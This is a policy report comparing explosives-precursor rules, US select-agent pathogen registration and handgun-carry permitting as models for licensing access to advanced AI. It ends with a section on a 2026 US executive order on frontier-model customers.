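The US permit for finished explosives has no general exemption for businesses. A mining company has to submit its managers and explosives handlers for checks, just as a one-person firm does. This is feasible for about 9,000 licences and permits but would be much harder for every farm in Europe. A future AI authority would therefore need a rough count of its professional users before deciding whether to exempt them.

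### What sellers must do

American dealers may sell explosives only to holders of a licence or permit. They must record each buyer's identity and intended use, and most violations carry up to ten years in prison. Dealers still have some responsibility for judging their customers, because the U.S. Code makes it a crime to hand over explosives with reasonable cause to believe that someone will use them in a violent crime, even if the buyer's permit is valid.

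A British shop must check a home user's licence and photo identification, then record the sale on the back of the licence, so that the next shop can see what the customer has already bought. This lets competing sellers share information without a central database, but only about home users, because professionals have no licence to write on.

Sellers in Britain and the EU must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. They look for customers who are vague about how they will use the product, ask for unusual amounts or insist on paying in cash. The duty covers attempted purchases too, so if a shop turns somebody away, the authorities should hear about it before that person has tried many others. A similar duty could be useful for AI companies, since a suspicious applicant refused by one provider can apply to another.

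None of these laws requires sellers to serve licensed customers. The US statute forbids sales to people without permits but does not oblige sellers to supply permit holders. EU law expressly allows a seller to refuse a suspicious transaction. A British shop may refuse a sale if the licence has no room left to record it, and the customer must then ask the Home Office for another sheet. British shops may also turn away customers who make the staff nervous, though ordinary discrimination law still forbids turning them away because of their race.

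As with drug distributors, the penalties all encourage sellers to refuse. A shop risks prosecution if it supplies the wrong person, but loses only a small sale if it refuses a licensed beekeeper. Refusals probably matter less for chemicals than they would for AI, because a chemical buyer can usually choose among many sellers. Only a few companies offer the strongest AI models, and if two or three of them refused the same licensed user, the licence might be of very little use.

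### Effects on attacks and on lawful users

The evidence that precursor controls prevent attacks is weak. The Commission stated in 2018 that bombers had used homemade explosives in the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU, including those in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. Both attacks came after the first regulation had taken effect, and the Commission concluded that precursors were still too easy to get. The Commission also listed the Madrid train bombings of 2004, but those bombers used dynamite from a Spanish mine, so controls on household chemicals would not have stopped them.

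These attacks do not show that the regulation failed, either. Countries enforced it unevenly, and many sellers knew little about it. The rules may also have stopped plots that never became public. Major bombings are so rare that a country could go five years without one by luck. Governments also usually tighten chemical sales, policing and surveillance together after an attack, so a fall in bombings would not show which measure had worked.

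Bombers can also switch materials. After the authorities restricted ammonium nitrate fertiliser in Northern Ireland in 1972, the Irish Republican Army kept making bombs from fertiliser that remained on sale. More recent terrorists have often used vehicles and knives. A drop in homemade bombs may therefore overstate how many lives the controls save, though pushing attackers towards less deadly methods may still be worthwhile.

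The British government did not try to put a value on the benefits of its 2023 changes, which followed the 2017 bombings at Manchester Arena and Parsons Green. It estimated the costs at about £600,000 over ten years, mostly to businesses. British officials usually value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the changes would pay for themselves if they saved one life about every 30 years. That seems plausible, but the case for the changes depends more on their low cost than on proof that they work.

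The estimated cost of the wider system was much higher. The Home Office's *EU Regulation on the Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors* (2013), an assessment for a public consultation, put the net cost of the original EU rules at £49.3 million before counting any lives saved. On the same valuation, the rules would have to prevent about 25 deaths to break even. Stopping one attack like the Manchester bombing, which killed 22 people, would nearly be enough.

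These estimates may miss some of the burdens on home users, such as giving up a hobby because the application is too much trouble. When the Home Office proposed maximum strengths for chemicals that even licence holders could buy, most of the objections came from members of the public. They argued that the limits would hurt them without improving security, and the Home Office dropped the idea.

The government must publish a review of the 2023 rules by October 2028. Businesses can tell the reviewers how burdensome the checks are and how often they report customers. To learn whether the checks catch dangerous people, the reviewers would also need to know what the police found when they followed up those reports.

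## Registration for work with dangerous pathogens

The United States controls work with the most dangerous germs mainly through the institutions that employ scientists. A university, company or government laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it may keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus, and the FBI checks everyone the institution wants to give access to. The programme turns away very few people, but its figures leave out scientists who cannot find an institution to put them forward for a check.

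In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by post using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The case prompted Congress to require the first version of these rules, which covered only transfers of dangerous agents. Congress extended the rules to possession and use in 2002, after anthrax spores sent through the post killed five people in autumn 2001.

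### The list and the certificate

Two government departments run the Federal Select Agent Program. The health department, through its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), covers threats to people, and the agriculture department covers threats to animals and plants. According to the programme's 2024 annual report, the newest available, their list had nearly 70 "select agents and toxins", including smallpox virus, ricin and a bacterium that wilts crops. Fourteen are in Tier 1, the group officials consider most open to deliberate misuse.

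An institution applies by listing the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the rooms they will use and the planned work. It also appoints a responsible official, who answers for compliance, writes the safety and security plans, trains staff and runs a drill at least once a year. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, so Harris would now need a working laboratory as well as a letterhead.

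The certificate normally lasts three years and covers only the agents and work the programme has approved. In 2024 officials approved 960 changes to registrations, more than half of them to the descriptions of scientists' work. There were 230 registered institutions, and officials carried out 196 inspections, some of them unannounced. The DEA, by contrast, does not routinely inspect doctors.

Such close supervision takes time. The programme had 15 new applications before it in 2024, only three of which had arrived that year. It approved seven, including one from 2019, applicants withdrew two, and the other six were still pending at the end of the year. The programme formally refused none, but an applicant who gives up after waiting five years has not really had a fair hearing.

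### Restricted persons

*Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), bars registered institutions from giving anyone access to these materials without government approval. Each applicant submits fingerprints and a form, and the FBI searches its records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person". Approval lasts up to three years.

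Congress wrote the categories of restricted person into criminal law in 2001. Most resemble the disqualifications for explosives, but the law also bars members of terrorist organisations and anyone acting for a government that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism.

Some of the bars depend on nationality or immigration status. People who are in the country unlawfully may not have access, and neither may nationals of listed states, such as Iran, unless they have permanent residence. An Iranian doctoral student with a valid visa and a clean record is therefore ineligible, even if she left Iran because she opposed its government. The rule has a security reason, since a hostile government can put pressure on relatives at home, but it treats every Iranian student as an equal risk. Even so, the pathogen law is more open to foreigners than the explosives law, since a visiting scientist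 from India may work with Ebola virus but generally may not handle dynamite.

In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, or about one for every 230 approvals. Seven were in the United States unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were drug users, one was under indictment and one was barred on mental-health grounds. No one was refused for being a national of a listed state, probably because universities know the rule and do not put such people forward. Between 10 and 30 people were refused in each of the previous nine years.

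A person who is refused can appeal. Four people did in 2024, and all of them lost. This is not very surprising, because the categories are matters of record and an appeal would usually succeed only if there had been a factual mistake. The law has no procedure for excusing an old conviction, unlike the law on explosives, which lets officials do so.

Beyond this fixed list, the statute also lets officials refuse anyone whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or being a foreign agent. When officials review such a refusal, they may rely on information that they withhold from the applicant for security reasons. An innocent applicant could find it almost impossible to answer evidence they are not allowed to see. The procedure would be fairer if an independent judge could see that evidence.

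### What the state decides and what the institution decides

Government approval makes a scientist eligible to enter a laboratory, but no laboratory has to let them in. The table shows how the system divides the main decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which agents need registration | The health and agriculture departments |
| Which people the law bars | Congress sets the categories and the FBI checks records |
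| Which agents, rooms and projects a certificate covers | The institution proposes and the programme approves |
| Who works in the laboratory | The institution, from among the people the programme has approved |
| Whether someone is suitable for Tier 1 work | The institution |
| Whether to supply a sample to another laboratory | The laboratory that has it, if the programme authorises the transfer |

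This division has practical advantages. Unlike the FBI, a head of department knows whether a new researcher is careless with needles, but the FBI can see a conviction in another state that the department might miss. The government also has little commercial interest in which university studies plague.

The 18 refusals in 2024 cover only the government's part of the screening. Nobody publishes how many people the institutions turned down or why. If a laboratory declines to hire a scientist whom the FBI would clear, the scientist has no right to appeal to the programme, though ordinary employment and discrimination law still applies. Registered laboratories also have no duty to share their samples with each other.

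The personal approval is partly portable between institutions. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 access approvals, because some of them used a single FBI check to work at more than one institution. Explosives workers, by contrast, need a new check for each employer.

### Scientists without an institution

Under the law, a person could in principle apply for registration alone, since eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* refers throughout to "an individual or entity". In practice they would need a secure laboratory, a responsible official, three sets of plans and enough money to wait for an inspection. More than three-quarters of registered institutions have laboratories at biosafety level 3, which typically have sealed rooms and controlled airflow. The programme's five types of registrant are all kinds of organisation.

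An independent scientist can instead join a registered laboratory as a guest researcher, if the laboratory agrees to put them forward. They can also work with strains so weakened that the programme has excluded them from the rules, or with small quantities of some toxins.

For live pathogens, these limits are reasonable. Someone growing plague bacteria in a garage endangers the neighbours even if they mean well and pass a background check. The need for a safe building justifies most of the burden on outsiders. An AI model that runs on the provider's computers needs no such building, so the case for making users find an institution is weaker, although Feldman and colleagues propose this for biological AI tools.

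Public and private institutions also face different checks. The FBI assesses private organisations and their owners as well as their staff, but it does not assess government agencies or accredited public universities as organisations, because they supposedly have similar safeguards already. However, the best-known suspect in an American germ attack worked for the Army.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades at the Army's infectious-disease institute in Fort Detrick, Maryland. After the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, he helped the FBI analyse spores from one of them. Investigators later came to believe he had sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court ever tested the evidence. In 2010 the Justice Department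 closed the case, naming him as the sole culprit.

Part of the evidence was genetic. FBI scientists found four unusual variants among the spores in the letters and looked for them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories. The FBI traced the few samples with all four variants to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Other people also had access to material from the flask, and the FBI ruled them out through ordinary detective work, which the committee did not review.

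The case is still relevant to vetting because there is good evidence that Ivins should not have had access, whether or not he sent the letters. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission. It reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental disturbance, beginning before the Army hired him, that would have disqualified him from his security clearance. The Army could have learned this from records he had given it permission to examine.

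The programme's present rules did not exist in 2001, but even if they had, its list of restricted persons would probably not have stopped him. He had no serious conviction, and private treatment does not trigger the mental-health bar, which requires a formal ruling or commitment. He kept working with anthrax for years after FBI checks became compulsory in 2003.

The government responded by adding an assessment of character. A 2010 executive order, reproduced on CustomsMobile, required officials to single out the agents that became Tier 1. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2012) then introduced stricter security for them. Institutions must assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must keep assessing them afterwards. Staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour, whether their own or a colleague's.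 Tier 1 laboratories also need several physical barriers and an alarm system. These rules applied to 119 institutions in 2024, slightly more than half of the total.

The regulations leave each institution to decide what makes someone unsuitable. One university might interview former employers, while another might do little more than look at a résumé. Relying on institutions is sensible because colleagues are more likely than a database check to detect that somebody is becoming unstable. However, it also lets a manager treat an awkward or unpopular scientist as a security risk, and it may discourage people from getting psychiatric help. The government's biosecurity advisory board had reviewed such schemes in 2009 and found too little evidence that they worked to justify a new national programme.

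Investigators can also suspect the wrong person. The FBI spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before it turned to Ivins. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Somebody in his position today could lose access to pathogens under the reasonable-suspicion clause long before being cleared.

### Evidence on safety

The programme's safety record looks good. Between 2003 and 2024, no worker at a registered laboratory died because of this work, and the programme knows of no resulting illness among the public. In 2024 it received no reports of theft. Laboratories reported losing agents nine times, but in eight cases the cause was poor record-keeping and in the other the laboratory found the missing material. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, such as spills and needle injuries, none of which made anybody ill. Unregistered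 laboratories, which often handle a dangerous germ before they know what it is, reported 190 of those releases.

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the programme has probably made the country safer. Its main evidence is that the programme suspended or revoked about ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when roughly 300 institutions were registered. The report infers that some laboratories would behave dangerously if nobody checked.

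That inference is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The ten cases occurred over 13 years, during which some institutions left and others joined, so fewer than one in 30 of all registrants lost their registration. A suspension also shows only that inspectors found a serious violation, not that they prevented an outbreak. The three experts whom Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed were all former CDC officials who knew the programme well from experience but may have been inclined to think that it worked.

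The programme has also missed serious failures. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria, which should have been dead, to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, according to testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A year earlier, staff had found old vials of smallpox in a government storeroom that nobody had checked for decades. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* reports that the programme knew of ten cases from 2003 to 2015 in which scientists had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and that GAO found another 11.

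Stricter screening of people would have done little to prevent these failures, because legitimate scientists made the mistakes. Better inspections might have helped. Bjork and Sosin (2017), as summarised by Anderson-Samways and Acharya, examined about 2,250 violations and found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones than scheduled inspections did. Former inspectors said that laboratories tidied up before scheduled visits.

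A public authority can have a conflict of interest even if it sells nothing. GAO warned in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that the programme lets some agencies oversee their own laboratories. CDC, for example, runs half of the programme and also has its own pathogen laboratories. The agriculture department inspects those laboratories, but GAO found that the inspectors sometimes relied on CDC colleagues for expertise.

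Outsiders cannot easily judge any of this because the programme, for security reasons, does not publish where the registered laboratories are, which agents they hold or the details of their violations. Its annual reports, which began in 2016, give only totals, but they are still more informative about refusals than anything the AI companies publish.

### Lists, risk assessments and engineered germs

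A list makes it clear who needs permission, because everyone who keeps a listed germ must register, whether at Harvard or at a small company. Inspectors also need less expertise to apply a list than to judge each experiment. In a 2009 survey of American biodefence researchers, 41 percent preferred the programme's clear rules to a more flexible safety handbook, although the published results do not show how many of the others preferred the handbook.

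The programme relies on a list of known dangers, which leaves out new ones. Anderson-Samways and Acharya find that it poorly covers pathogens that scientists could engineer to spread more easily or kill more people, which may be the greatest biological threat. Someone who altered an unlisted virus in this way would generally not need to register. The list does include a few engineered pathogens, such as hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, and scientists need special approval for certain experiments with listed agents. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests about such experiments. Only 20 met the definition of an experiment needing approval, and CDC refused eight of those 20.

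Even the boundaries of a listed species can be unclear. By 2016, doubts about whether a microbe counted as a select agent had led to the destruction of a collection in 13 documented cases. The list also changes slowly. Officials are supposed to review it every two years, but an agriculture department revision published in the Federal Register (2024) came from a file opened in 2019. It took effect in January 2025 and removed three species of *Brucella*, which had been among the agents laboratories most often registered to keep.

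Canada requires laboratories to have a licence for most work with human pathogens, including engineered ones that are not on any list of special threats. To do research, a laboratory must explain how it will identify and control risks, such as misuse of the results. Scientists must tell the laboratory's licence holder and safety officer about work that could make a pathogen more virulent or contagious. A short list of especially sensitive agents has tougher security rules, including clearances for staff, but it accounts for only 0.2 percent of regulated work.

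Anderson-Samways and Acharya think Canada deals better with uncertain risks, and the logic of its system is convincing. But their evidence is mostly about the written rules, and they found little on whether the rules prevent accidents. Canada's broader licence did not solve the problem of insiders either. In 2021 its national microbiology laboratory dismissed two scientists over security concerns, though both had held security clearances. The intelligence service concluded that one of them had lied about ties to Chinese institutions.

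Judging risks case by case also makes equal treatment harder, because experts often disagree about whether an experiment could produce a pandemic virus. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2010 that scientists could not use a genetic sequence alone to predict an organism's danger with enough certainty for regulation. CDC officials may also prefer lists because they fear being held liable for misjudging a risk, according to one former official.

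The United States covers some of the gap through conditions on research grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that these policies generally do not reach privately funded work. A draft policy from NIH (2026) would extend biosafety rules to a much wider range of hazards and require each institution to submit a written assurance for NIH approval, valid for four years. It would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that the vague wording of another new federal policy, on risky pathogen research, worried even some supporters of tighter controls. The wording could leave researchers unsure which projects the government will support.

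### The cost to research

Registered laboratories mostly complain about delay. GAO reported in 2017 that simple changes to a registration took weeks or months and major ones a year or more. One laboratory lost a grant because officials took more than a year to approve a change its project required. Laboratories also complained that some inspectors demanded good practices that the law did not require, so their obligations could depend on who inspected them.

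The programme has become faster at issuing inspection reports. In 2016, about 27 percent of CDC's reports missed the target of 30 business days, and one took 224. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 88 percent of its reports on time. These figures do not show how long scientists now wait for permission to start new work.

Some researchers avoid the system. A former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya about a professor of infectious diseases who refused to work with listed agents because of the paperwork. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 percent of researchers in the field said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 percent had spent research money on security upgrades. The number of registered institutions has fallen from roughly 300 in 2016 to 230. Institutions that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, possibly because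 the burden had outweighed the benefit or because a project had finished.

Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how the laws of 2001 and 2002 affected science in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws, and compared them with publications on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital germ that is not on the list. For both listed agents, more papers appeared each year, more scientists wrote them, and more organisations worked together. The researchers had expected a few large institutions to become gatekeepers for the whole field, but found that this had not happened.

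They also found two signs of harm. Authors entered and left research on the listed agents faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Each million dollars of US research funding also produced far fewer papers, equivalent to a two- to fivefold increase in the cost per paper.

The study cannot separate the effect of the rules on that rise from the effect of biodefence funding, which the government increased enormously after the anthrax letters, at about the same time as it tightened access. New laboratories take years to build and to publish anything, and the extra projects that a sudden increase in funding pays for may be less productive than the first ones. The comparison with *Klebsiella* helps to rule out general changes in scientific publishing, but research on that germ had neither the new rules nor the extra money. A better comparison would be a pathogen that got the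 money without the rules, if one existed. The study also could not count the papers that scientists never wrote because they had chosen a germ that was easier to work with.

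## Handgun-carry permits with and without official discretion

US states have used both fixed criteria and official discretion to license the carrying of concealed handguns in public. Since 1980 most states have moved to fixed criteria, at different times, so researchers can compare crime before and after the change. Some officials with discretion sold permits or traded them for donations. Violent crime probably rose after states gave up discretion, although researchers still argue about this, and it is unclear how much of the earlier protection came from the officials' judgment.

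### Two kinds of permit and the *Bruen* decision

Discretionary ("may-issue") carry laws let officials refuse people with clean records, for example because they have no special need for a gun. Fixed-criteria ("shall-issue") laws do not, but they usually require a background check and often a training course.

The number of states that gave residents a right to carry a concealed handgun rose from five at the start of the 1980s to 42 by 2022, according to *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?* (VerBruggen 2022), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Parker, in *Guns in Public*, counts 29 states that have dropped their permit requirement for carrying a handgun since 2013, so that anyone who may legally own one can carry it.

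New York kept its discretionary law for more than a century. Applicants who wanted to carry a gun for self-defence had to show "proper cause", which the state's courts took to mean a greater need for protection than other people had. Robert Nash cited recent robberies in his neighbourhood, but the licensing officer let him carry a gun only for hunting and target shooting.

In *New York State Rifle and Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down the proper-cause test by six votes to three. It held that the Second Amendment protects a right to carry a handgun in public for self-defence, and that New York had not shown a historical tradition of making ordinary citizens prove a special need. The Court allowed fixed-criteria systems to continue because they use background checks and training courses to test whether applicants are law-abiding and responsible, and don't require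 them to explain why they want a gun.

### Delay, fees and character

A state that opposes guns can still make a fixed-criteria permit hard to get. The Court warned that "lengthy wait times" or "exorbitant fees" could make such a system unconstitutional. But it did not say how long a wait or how high a fee would be too much, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out.

Courts have since only partly answered this. In the Ninth Circuit's *Yukutake v. Lopez* (2025), a case about permits to buy handguns in Hawaii, one appeals judge read *Bruen* as requiring "narrow, objective and definite standards" and forbidding abusive delays. No other judge joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind other courts. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, found in 2025 that challengers were unlikely to defeat a $2.50 fee for background checks on people buying ammunition. That ruling does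 not settle whether a state may charge several hundred dollars for a carry permit.

Illinois has gone furthest in protecting fixed-criteria systems. In 2025 its supreme court upheld the state's carry licence without applying the historical test that *Bruen* had applied to New York's. The Harvard Law Review comment *People v. Thompson* (2026) argues that the court derived this exception from a footnote and a concurring opinion, and that the exception could become broad enough to leave the test with little effect.

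Tests of character can also bring discretion back. After *Bruen*, New York required applicants to have "good moral character" and to list their social-media accounts. In *Antonyuk v. James* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked the social-media rule but let the character test stand, though individual applicants could still challenge their own refusals. In 2022, California's attorney general encouraged local offices to use a similar test. VerBruggen describes one local policy that excluded anyone arrested in the previous five years, whatever the outcome, and another that listed "fiscal stability" and the "absence of hatred and racism" as considerations, which two officials could easily judge differently for the same applicant.

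### Bribes and donations

The New York City police department's licence division decided who could have a gun. Alex Lichtenstein, a former neighbourhood patrol leader, charged clients for help with their applications and paid officers tens of thousands of dollars in cash to approve them quickly. A federal judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Paul Dean, once the division's second-in-command, had accepted gifts and favours while approving licences. When he retired, he conspired to bribe his former colleagues, and he was sentenced to 18 months (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former New York City Police Department Official Sentenced To 18 Months*). AP's *Ex-NYPD official gets 18 months prison in gun license scam* reports that Dean told the judge the rules were "thrown out the window" in return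 for bribes.

The prosecutor said that some of the licences went to applicants with convictions for crimes involving weapons or violence. Federal News Network reported that the department had revoked more than 100 licences while reviewing over 400 applications. The division's discretion therefore gave honest applicants a reason to pay, and it did not keep out dangerous applicants who were willing to pay.

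In Santa Clara County, California, the sheriff's office decided who got a permit. The county's district attorney alleged in 2020 that the office did not review applications that ordinary people sent by post, while Captain James Jensen met people he considered VIPs at Starbucks and helped them fill in the form. A security company agreed to donate as much as $90,000 to get permits for its bodyguards. A jury convicted Jensen of bribery and conspiracy over this scheme in 2024, bringing the number of people convicted to five (San Jose Inside's *Jury Convicts Former Santa Clara County Sheriff's Captain of Bribery*). He was later sentenced to ten months in jail. Another of the five, a gunmaker, had admitted a misdemeanour over a large donation supporting the sheriff's 2018 re-election, according to Mercury News' *Major guilty plea in Santa Clara County gun permit corruption case*.

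The sheriff, Laurie Smith, faced a civil trial for misconduct in office rather than criminal charges. A jury found her guilty on all six counts, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office, which prosecuted the case because local prosecutors had conflicts of interest.

Prosecutors did not win every case. They accused Thomas Moyer, Apple's head of global security, of offering to donate iPads to the sheriff's office in exchange for permits. In April 2025 a jury acquitted him, along with Jensen on separate charges, and could not reach a verdict on Rick Sung, the former undersheriff (Los Gatan). Prosecutors said they would seek to retry Sung. Bribery can be hard to prove when an official may lawfully approve or refuse almost anyone, because there is no correct decision to compare with the official's.

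Fixed criteria would have made these schemes harder to run. The security company's bodyguards could have demanded permits if they met the conditions, so the sheriff would have had less to sell. But officials could still have sold faster service, and a corrupt officer can ignore a criminal record under either kind of law. Deadlines, written reasons and outside audits would help. These safeguards would matter for AI licensing too, because a security firm racing a competitor might pay a lot to get its licence a few months earlier.

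### Unequal access by race and place

There is little data on how often discretionary offices refused applicants of different races. Martin Luther King Jr. applied for a carry permit in Alabama in 1956, after somebody bombed his house, and the authorities refused him despite his strong need for one. But one refusal in the segregated South is weak evidence of bias in New York in 2021. Researchers would need the race and qualifications of both successful and refused applicants to measure bias there.

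Slightly more information is available about differences between places. NRA-ILA's *It's a Feature, not a Bug* (2023) reports that the number of permits in New York City fell after *Bruen*, even though the ruling should have made them easier to get. NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, wants looser rules. A fall in permits could come from slower processing, fewer applications or more refusals, which would have different remedies.

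Costs differ greatly even among places with fixed criteria. In Wisconsin, VerBruggen paid $89 for a class and $40 for a five-year permit. In Washington, D.C., the law professor Randy Barnett paid $380 for the application, fingerprints and 18 hours of training. He had to renew every two years for $235 each time, including another course. Keeping a permit for five years would cost about $850 in Washington and $129 in Wisconsin. Both systems apply the same criteria to every applicant, but a cleaner in Washington may be unable to afford the fees or take the time off work.

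### Evidence on violent crime

RAND, a research organisation that has reviewed studies of gun laws for a decade, has become more confident that fixed-criteria laws increase violence. An earlier edition of its review found only "limited" evidence of this, and only for violent crime overall. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) raised the rating to "supportive", its highest. The fifth and final edition (RAND, 2026) draws on 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that this edition found supportive evidence that these laws increase homicides and overall violent crime, and moderate evidence that they increase assaults.

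The best-known study covers 33 states that adopted right-to-carry laws, which either set fixed criteria for a permit or require no permit. Donohue, Aneja and Weber summarise and defend their results in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime* (2019). To estimate what would have happened in Texas without its law, they built a "synthetic" Texas by blending other states with similar earlier crime and demographics. The blend was nearly 60 percent California, about a third Wisconsin and a tenth Nebraska. They did the same for the other states. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was on average about 14 percent higher in the real states than in the synthetic ones. A more traditional comparison of states over time showed a rise of 9 percent.

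Their study did not find a robust effect on homicide. VerBruggen thinks this is odd, because guns are supposed to make violence deadlier, and police record homicides much more reliably than assaults. But *Easiness of Legal Access to Concealed Firearm Permits and Homicide Rates* compared fixed-criteria and discretionary states from 1991 to 2015 and found that fixed criteria were associated with 6.5 percent more homicides.

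### The dispute over method

Moody and Marvell (2019), in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, argue that the 9 percent result depends on giving populous states more weight. When they weighted every state equally, they found no significant effect. They also object that the synthetic states do not account for the main causes of crime in the years after a law passes. Using their own version of the method, they found no significant net effect across the 33 states.

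Donohue and colleagues reply that population weights are necessary to measure the effect on the average American. They illustrate this with two of their critics' own estimates, a 19.5 percent rise in violent crime in Texas and a 36 percent fall in Wyoming. Weighting the two states equally gives an average fall of about 8 percent, but Texas has nearly 50 times as many people, so weighting by population gives a rise of 18 percent. They add that the Wyoming figure is wrong because it counts differences that existed before the law as effects of the law. They also found coding errors, such as treating North and South Dakota as if they had never adopted these laws. Donohue and colleagues calculate that simply combining the critics' synthetic-state estimates gives a 16 percent rise.

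Donohue and colleagues have the stronger argument about weights if the question is how many people these laws harmed. But a result that changes so much with the weights suggests that the laws' effect varies from place to place. Donohue, Cai and colleagues later found support for this in a study of US cities, *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (2022). The effect was concentrated in cities with more than 250,000 people, where violent crime rose by 20 percent.

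Not everyone considers the question settled. VerBruggen ran several newer statistical models and mostly found no clear effect. *Examining the Impact of Permitless Firearm Legislation and COVID-19 on Crime*, a November 2025 paper, also concludes that research on carry laws has not shown a robust pattern. RAND's reading seems more likely to be right, because it rests on many more studies and because results showing a fall in crime have become rare, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

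### What discretion was doing

These studies do not directly measure how well officials judged applicants. Discretionary offices approved fewer people, and some states had previously banned concealed carrying altogether. Even an office that refused most applicants at random would have reduced the number of people carrying guns. The rise in crime could therefore mean that officials had been good at spotting dangerous people, or just that more people started carrying guns.

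The city study gives some support to the second explanation. In the large cities, gun thefts rose by about 50 percent after the laws changed, and the share of violent crimes that police solved fell by about 9 percent. Donohue, Cai and colleagues estimate that these changes may explain at least 30 percent of the rise in violent crime. A thief can steal a gun from a law-abiding permit holder's car, and no test of the holder's character would prevent that. Moody and the economist John Lott dispute the findings on both theft and policing, according to NRA-ILA's *Crime Prevention Research Center* (2024). If the findings are right, an AI licensing authority should worry about stolen accounts as well as dishonest applicants, and the risk of theft would grow with every licence it issued.

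Better criteria may recover some of the safety that states lose by giving up discretion. *Impact of Changes to Concealed-Carry Weapons Laws* (Doucette, McCourt and colleagues, 2023) found that gun assaults rose by 9.5 percent on average after states adopted fixed criteria. But it found no increase in gun violence where the law also barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours, which are less serious than the felonies that already disqualify people everywhere. This is encouraging because convictions are on record, so officials can apply the rule to everyone alike. However, this is only one study, and it also found an unexplained rise in killings without guns.

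The case for training is more tentative. RAND advises states to consider whether further permit conditions or rules against gun theft could offset the harm, but this advice is not a finding that any particular measure works. Training might teach an honest person to store a gun safely, but it would do little to stop someone who already intended to misuse it.

Removing the permit altogether may cause further harm. Parker studied eleven states that did this between 2015 and 2019 and found that violent crime rose by about 7 percent within a year and gun assaults by about 12 percent. Assaults without guns did not change significantly. Gun assaults began to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks gun owners reacted early, but something else may have driven the increase. The eleven states were less urban than average, so the results may not apply to Texas or Florida.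 If the results do apply more widely, even a permit that officials must grant to every qualified applicant is worth having.

Someone designing a licence therefore does not face a simple choice between fairness and safety, because a longer list of disqualifications can screen people more strictly while still treating like cases alike. Any such list is still a crude measure of danger, as with explosives permits. Official discretion could correct its mistakes, but the records from New York City and Santa Clara give little reason to expect that it would.

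### Limits of the comparison

The most important difference from AI is that the Constitution protects a right to carry a handgun, so a state needs a good reason to refuse a permit. No court has recognised a right to use a particular AI model. The US government could therefore have much more discretion over which customers get access to AI, as it did in June 2026, without violating *Bruen*. Congress could still choose fixed criteria, though the courts would not require them.

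A carry permit also does not involve the gun's supplier. It lets people carry a gun they usually bought from an ordinary shop, so the gun cases cannot show what happens when a licensed user still depends on a company's willingness to sell.

Gun crime is common enough for researchers to detect a change of 10 percent, whereas one dangerous AI user might cause a disaster that has never happened before. Wrongly approving one more applicant could therefore do far more harm in AI, and the disaster might come without warning after a decade of good statistics. States also changed their gun laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had changed their laws with states that had not. A national AI licence that started everywhere on the same day would not allow that comparison.

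## US government approval of AI customers in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding which customers could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It acted without a law written for this purpose, published no criteria and gave excluded customers no known way to appeal. The formal restrictions lasted 18 days, but officials kept some influence over who gets early access to later models, under a framework that the White House had not published by mid-October.

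### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An early draft would have made government vetting of new models compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It would apply to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency sets using classified tests. Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

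- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

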